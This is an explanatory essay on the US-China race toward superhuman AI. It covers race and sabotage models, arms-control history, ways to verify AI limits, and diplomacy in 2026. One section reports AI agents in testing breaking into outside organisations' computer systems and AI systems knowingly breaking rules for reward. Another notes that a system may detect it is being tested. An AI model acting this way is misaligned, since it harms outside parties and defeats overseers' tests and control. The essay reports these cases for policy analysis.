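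None of this shows that disaster is likely. James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found the evidence too weak to justify extreme confidence either that power-seeking AI is a great danger to humanity or that it is no danger. That seems a fair summary, and this uncertainty is enough to make rushing to build superhuman AI unwise.

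A race would leave less time for safety research, make the United States and China less willing to share it, and hide the work from outside critics. It would also give the least cautious developer the most influence. Suppose five projects judge independently whether a dangerous system is safe to use, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%.

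Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack. Until superhuman AI exists, officials will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over what looks like a harmless data centre. But officials who don't take the technology seriously enough to fight over it may not take its dangers seriously either. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a race would give both powers more reason to fight over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

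### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote a paper opposing an American Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang had urged Trump to win "the AI War" only weeks before the paper came out. The three argue that satellites would easily spot a compound of chips in the desert, and that rivals such as China would act rather than wait for the result.

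They call the alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power would know that a bid for dominance would lead its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin by spying, then secretly tamper with the AI's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Building the data centre underground would not help much, because it could take three to five times as long and the site would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

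Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and only needs to be maintained. They want governments to state in advance what they would do at each stage, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

History only partly supports them. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against this, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States also didn't attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, when it was the only country with the bomb. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq, like Iran, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Secret sabotage between nuclear powers is quite plausible, but open attacks are much less so.

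Secret sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers keep copies of their work, so an attack might delay them by only a few months. If a rival needed five successful attacks in a row to hold a project back, and each had an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five would succeed would be about 33%.

The greater worry is that the threat of sabotage would make a crisis more dangerous. Under mutual assured destruction, a government can wait, because its submarines can still retaliate after an attack. A government that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, and it can't see how close its rival is. The American analysts who expected hundreds of Soviet missiles in 1961 could at least have counted launchers, but progress inside a data centre is invisible from outside. A government could therefore overestimate its rival's progress and attack a project that threatened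 nobody. Inspections would reduce this danger, but they require much of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace. This makes the proposal more convincing as a warning against a crash programme than as a way to keep the peace.

### What if the other side races anyway?

Supporters of a race can reply that China may build superhuman AI whatever the United States does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government that is certain its rival will race gets a payoff of 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it should race. The reply is sound if China will race, but the public evidence about its aims does not make that certain. A government that suspects a secret project should first spend heavily on finding out whether one exists, since the Allies' neglect of intelligence about Germany was one of their worst mistakes.

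A government can also make a rival's project safer without joining the race. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of superhuman AI, so each has a selfish reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives the leader time for safety work is harder to dismiss. If that work takes six months and the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader can do it and still finish first. But leads in AI have been short. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI did, which would be too short a lead for six months of safety work. A longer lead would also give the rival more reason to attack. And the leader would have to choose to slow down, which Rendall and colleagues doubt the Trump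 administration would do, because it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superhuman AI would do what people want.

### A model of the trade between safety and speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) how competition can make even a leading team careless. In their model, each team has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first.

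The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A is 0.2 ahead of team B, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. A would like to be completely safe, but if it chose a safety level of 1, B could choose just under 0.8 and finish first. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.8 to B, compared with 0.5 if it let A win. If A cut its safety to 0.6, B would still gain by undercutting it, since winning would be worth almost 0.4 and losing 0.3. B stops gaining only when A goes down to 0.4, because winning and losing are then both worth 0.2 to B.

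A therefore wins with a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if A had won with full safety, but B couldn't be trusted to let A do so. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving A's lead to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster to 80%.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and every team knows all of them.

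| Enmity | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 19% | 39% | 58% |
| **0.5** | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| **1** | 67% | 83% | 91% |

More teams make disaster more likely because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader. Enmity between teams also raises the risk, because the runner-up will accept more danger to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a possible remedy. Firms would promise to give away much of any enormous profits from AI, so that winning matters less.

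Information also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. If two teams with an enmity of 0.5 know nothing about either team's capability, both choose full safety, because cutting safety would certainly make their AI more dangerous but might not decide the race. If both teams know each other's capability and their own, the average chance of disaster is 42%, because a team that knows it is behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. People seem to behave similarly. In a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

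But the result about information depends on each team choosing only once. Over a long race, a team may hold back as long as it can see its rival doing the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance. They found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, and that firms race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Their account of information seems the better guide for governments that face each other for decades.

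Other assumptions make the original model's predictions too pessimistic. In the model, safety work only slows a team down, although customers and generals also want AI that does as they ask. The first team to finish wins the whole prize, and teams cannot make agreements. However, the model assumes that every team judges the risk correctly. A team that underestimates the danger will cut safety further than the model predicts.

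Suppose, in the same model, that four American companies and one Chinese company are racing with an enmity of 0.5. The average chance of disaster is 67%. If the American government merges the four American companies into one project, two teams remain and the chance falls to 42%. This is a good argument for a state project, and one that Aschenbrenner's supporters could use more. But a Manhattan Project would also signal to both countries that losing is intolerable. If enmity rose to 1 as a result, the chance of disaster would return to 67%.

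### When AI agents broke their limits

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on such incidents as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. These agents were far from superhuman, and the companies were able to stop them, but the incidents make it hard to dismiss the problem as science fiction.

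OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and stopped more work after another incident in September. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Both companies were competing fiercely for customers and investors, so competition does not always prevent caution. However, the pauses were voluntary and came only after the companies' agents had attacked outsiders.

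A state project might be harder to stop. One of the organisations attacked in July disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and the companies later faced questions from the press, investors and Congress. A government running a secret project could classify such an incident and carry on.

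## Can rival states agree to limit military AI?

A government would find it harder to hide a dangerous AI project if it had promised its rivals not to start one and they had some way of checking. The usual objection that enemies don't keep such promises is only partly right, because rivals can restrain themselves over some weapons and in some circumstances. The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their most important weapons in 1972, while the Soviets were arming North Vietnam against American troops. But the same two countries had failed to reach an agreement in 1946, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons from the day it took effect.

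### Four attempts at control

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States in talks at the United Nations, proposed to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority that would own or manage the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. The idea came from a report that Robert Oppenheimer largely wrote. He and his colleagues doubted that inspectors could catch a country quietly diverting uranium from its own plant. If no country could legally have such a plant, finding one would prove a violation. Baruch added the condition that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

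The two sides couldn't agree on whether disarmament or controls should come first. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs, about nine in all, until the controls were working. Soviet diplomats wanted a ban first, with all bombs destroyed within three months, and detailed controls later. Stalin was also unlikely to let foreign inspectors roam a closed country where his own bomb programme was well under way.

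In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe find that although the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy was very radical, it won support from hard-headed American officials and much of the public. But the support was fragile, and some backers mainly wanted the Soviets to take the blame for refusing the plan. The UN's atomic commission endorsed it in the last days of December 1946, a few days after the first Soviet reactor started up. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

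The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them, and those countries promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to have any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the uranium and plutonium at declared sites, seal containers and leave cameras running. They aim to notice if anyone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

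President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Most members gave up little, because they had no serious weapons programme and several had American protection. Inspectors could also miss a determined cheat. Iraq ran a secret programme partly at a site they were visiting, and they learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The treaty has been much better at keeping other countries from building nuclear weapons than at making the nuclear powers disarm.

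In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have no more than two sites each for shooting down long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors per site. They later cut the limit to one site each. They also froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.

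The limit on defences held for 30 years because both countries were vulnerable and could not realistically change that. A better shield would only have led the other side to build more missiles, and the shields of the time didn't work well. The Americans shut down their one site in 1976, soon after it opened. The Soviets did cheat, by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to pull it down.

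The freeze on missiles covered launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and its weapons programme expanded enormously under the ban. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because the same fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft because it thought the inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories.

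President Nixon could give up biological weapons without inspections because his advisers thought these added little to the country's nuclear weapons. Most other countries did not want biological weapons either, and have probably kept to the 1972 ban. The ban did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons and secretly kept making them after signing.

### What made agreement possible

These cases suggest four conditions for an agreement between rivals. Both sides should be vulnerable, so that neither expects to win by continuing the race. The weapons should be easy to count, and inspection should not reveal too much else. Whatever the two sides give up should have little military value.

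The conditions can partly make up for one another. In the earlier example, two invented states, A and B, were deciding whether to automate their air defences. Each gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both automate and 4 if it automates alone. Suppose they sign an agreement to hold back and A considers cheating. If B notices in time, it automates too, and A gets only 2. If the chance of B noticing in time is *d*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, or 4 − 2*d*. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so A does better to keep it if *d* is above 50%. In this example, inspectors could miss nearly half of all cheating and still deter it.

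| Value of cheating unnoticed | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| **2.9** | None |
| **3.2** | 17% |
| **4** | 50% |
| **10** | 88% |

The first row resembles the American view of biological weapons, in which a promise was enough without inspectors. The last row is closer to how some people imagine superhuman AI. If leaders believed that cheating successfully even once would bring lasting dominance, verification, or checking that the parties are keeping an agreement, would have to be extremely good.

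Better inspection can also make a country less safe. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating often shows a potential attacker where to strike. Countries have reason to worry, since American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The 1972 agreements avoided this problem because each side could already see the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither revealed much by signing.

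The judgements in the next table are rough, particularly for AI.

| | Are both sides vulnerable? | Can anyone count it? | Is inspection tolerable? | Military value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | No, only one had the bomb | Mostly | Not to Stalin | Very high |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Partly | Yes | To most members | Low for most |
| **Limits of 1972** | Yes | Yes | Yes, from space | Modest |
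| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Partly | No | Never agreed | Low, except in Soviet eyes |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Partly | Drones yes, autonomy no | Barely | High |
| **AI in nuclear launch decisions** | Yes | No | No | Low |
| **Training very large models** | Yes, if control could fail | Chips and data centres | Perhaps | High, possibly enormous |

Autonomous weapons look like the hardest of the three AI cases. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let drones pick their own targets, and dozens of countries can build drones from commercial parts, so a deal between two great powers would not be enough. Narrower limits are more promising. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them much, and the ban has largely held, partly because officers could do without such weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (The News,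 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Armed forces could give up some of the weapons it would prohibit more easily than a drone that attacks tanks.

A promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons may hold without verification, as long as nobody expects it to cover the software that interprets warning data. No nuclear state would let inspectors into its command bunkers, but a leader who wants to keep control of that decision gains little by breaking the promise.

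### Why software is hard to count

Limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which take months to dig and stay where they are. A software update can quickly turn a drone steered by a pilot into one that chooses its own targets, and it will look the same in a satellite photograph. Inspectors could ask to read the software, but this might teach them how to fool the drone, and its owner could load a different version after they left. Deleting a model also doesn't help if somebody has kept a copy.

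Data centres for training very large models are much easier to find, because a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws around 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes. Governments could track the chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, by registering each one when it leaves the factory and checking later that it is where its owner says it is.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would later hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots. They could check a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If 1% of a country's declared chips had been used for a forbidden project, a sample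 of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

This works only for chips the inspectors know about, and American export controls may make it harder to know about them all. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China is building its own chip industry in response, so a reliable count would eventually require inspectors in Chinese factories as well.

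Limits based on computing power also go out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, about 1,600 chips could do what had taken 100,000. Counting chips is almost useless for limiting autonomous weapons, because a trained model small enough to guide a drone runs on cheap hardware.

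Governments might check how people control weapons. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that a weapon should record the operator's command and the data behind each attack. The state would deposit a short code, computed from the record, with an international body. If the state was later accused of letting a machine attack on its own, it could produce the full record, and the body could use the code to confirm that nobody had altered it. Without an accusation, the state could keep the record secret. But the record would show only that a person had given the command, so an officer who approved a target every ten seconds would pass the check.

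Governments could also observe each other's safety tests, or at least exchange test procedures. This would reveal less than inspecting the systems, and it would help most in preventing accidents that neither side wants. But a pass would prove little if the system had detected that it was being tested.

Rival states can agree to limit some conduct without inspectors because each side can see what the other does. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to stop dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships, such as mock attacks. The targeted crew could report any violation, and officers from both navies met every year to review the complaints. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft. Rules on how close an unmanned vessel may come to another country's warship would not limit what anyone builds,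 but they could prevent a misunderstanding from starting a clash, for example near Taiwan.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese government's account of the meeting agreed. The two presidents also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither government promised to change anything or to show the other how its command system works. The statement is not a treaty and did not bind Biden's successor.

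During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They added detail at a summit in Washington that September. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that a White House fact sheet contains the same two promises but calls the technology "super intelligence".

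These are commitments to talk, and none of them limits a weapon or a model. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". The dialogue is also part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* names its leaders as Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had already held a first session and were to meet again by the end of November. Neither man holds a military command, but the governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

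The incident channel could be the most useful part, but it needs a lot of routine preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share and find technical staff to share them. One likely case is an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command.

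Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If both leaders said this, it is wider than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. A general's order to begin an offensive would satisfy it, even if machines chose every target from then on. Nobody has defined "major military operation" either, and a flash war might start with an operation too small to count as one.

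In the Chinese account quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), however, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of military operations. The main evidence for the military promise is therefore a television interview with a Treasury secretary. Over a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

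Trump's other remarks in Shenzhen make a stricter agreement look unlikely for now. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he told Asian and Pacific leaders the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi called for closer coordination on safety. China is behind in advanced chips, so it has an interest in an agreement that would slow the United States, much as the Soviets wanted American bombs destroyed first in 1946. This helps to explain American suspicion, though the proposal may still be sincere.

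### The Geneva conference

That same week, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Its group of experts had instructions to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The group adopted its final report on 4 September. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates had by then removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

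Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the November conference to open formal negotiations. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China may have to give up little, because in 2018 it wanted to ban only lethal machines that nobody can stop once they have started, which hardly any army would want.

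*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but news reports support the outline of his account. Supporters first gave up the demand that the result be binding. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., governments would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

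The final decision commits the parties to spend two years drafting an instrument by consensus. The experts will also recommend its legal status, and it could still become a binding protocol. Nobody has to stop developing or using any weapon in the meantime. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The governments have made some progress on paper, moving from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one, but Russia and the United States can still veto it in 2028.

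The two opponents behaved somewhat differently. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 accused Russia of deliberate obstruction, while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. The American delegation also mentioned the talks in Shenzhen on human control, but it would not agree to make such control a legal requirement.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one outside the UN talks, where any country can block agreement, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Russia couldn't block such a treaty, but it wouldn't be bound by it unless it joined. It never joined the cluster munitions ban and has used the weapons heavily in Ukraine. The United States didn't join either, and sent Ukraine thousands of its own. A treaty without the main military powers could still discourage arms makers in member countries and put some pressure on other countries, but it would do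 little to slow a competition between the United States and China.

### First steps or cheap talk?

One reason for hope about this diplomacy is that nuclear arms control also began with talk. During the Cuban missile crisis, officials in Washington took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missiles and missile defences. The hotline and the accident agreement removed no weapons and had no inspectors, but they gave officials practice in dealing with each other, and both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel quoted by VOA that the September results may be close to the most that relations allow, but that talking could still build confidence.

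A sceptic would say the leaders have promised only what they would have done anyway, in words vague enough to allow almost any conduct. American and Chinese officials had first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular meetings followed. Communication channels can also fail when they are most needed. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

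Both readings fit parts of the record. The Lima statement calls for something each country already wants, so it can probably survive without verification, but it also changes little. The Shenzhen understanding is much weaker evidence of restraint, because armed forces have good reasons to want machines that fight on their own and nobody has agreed on what its terms mean. The incident channel is the closest match to the Cold War measures, and its progress will be fairly easy to judge. If the two governments require their companies to report incidents and agree on what to tell each other, they will have accepted some burden and embarrassment for the sake of safety. By late November they had announced neither step.
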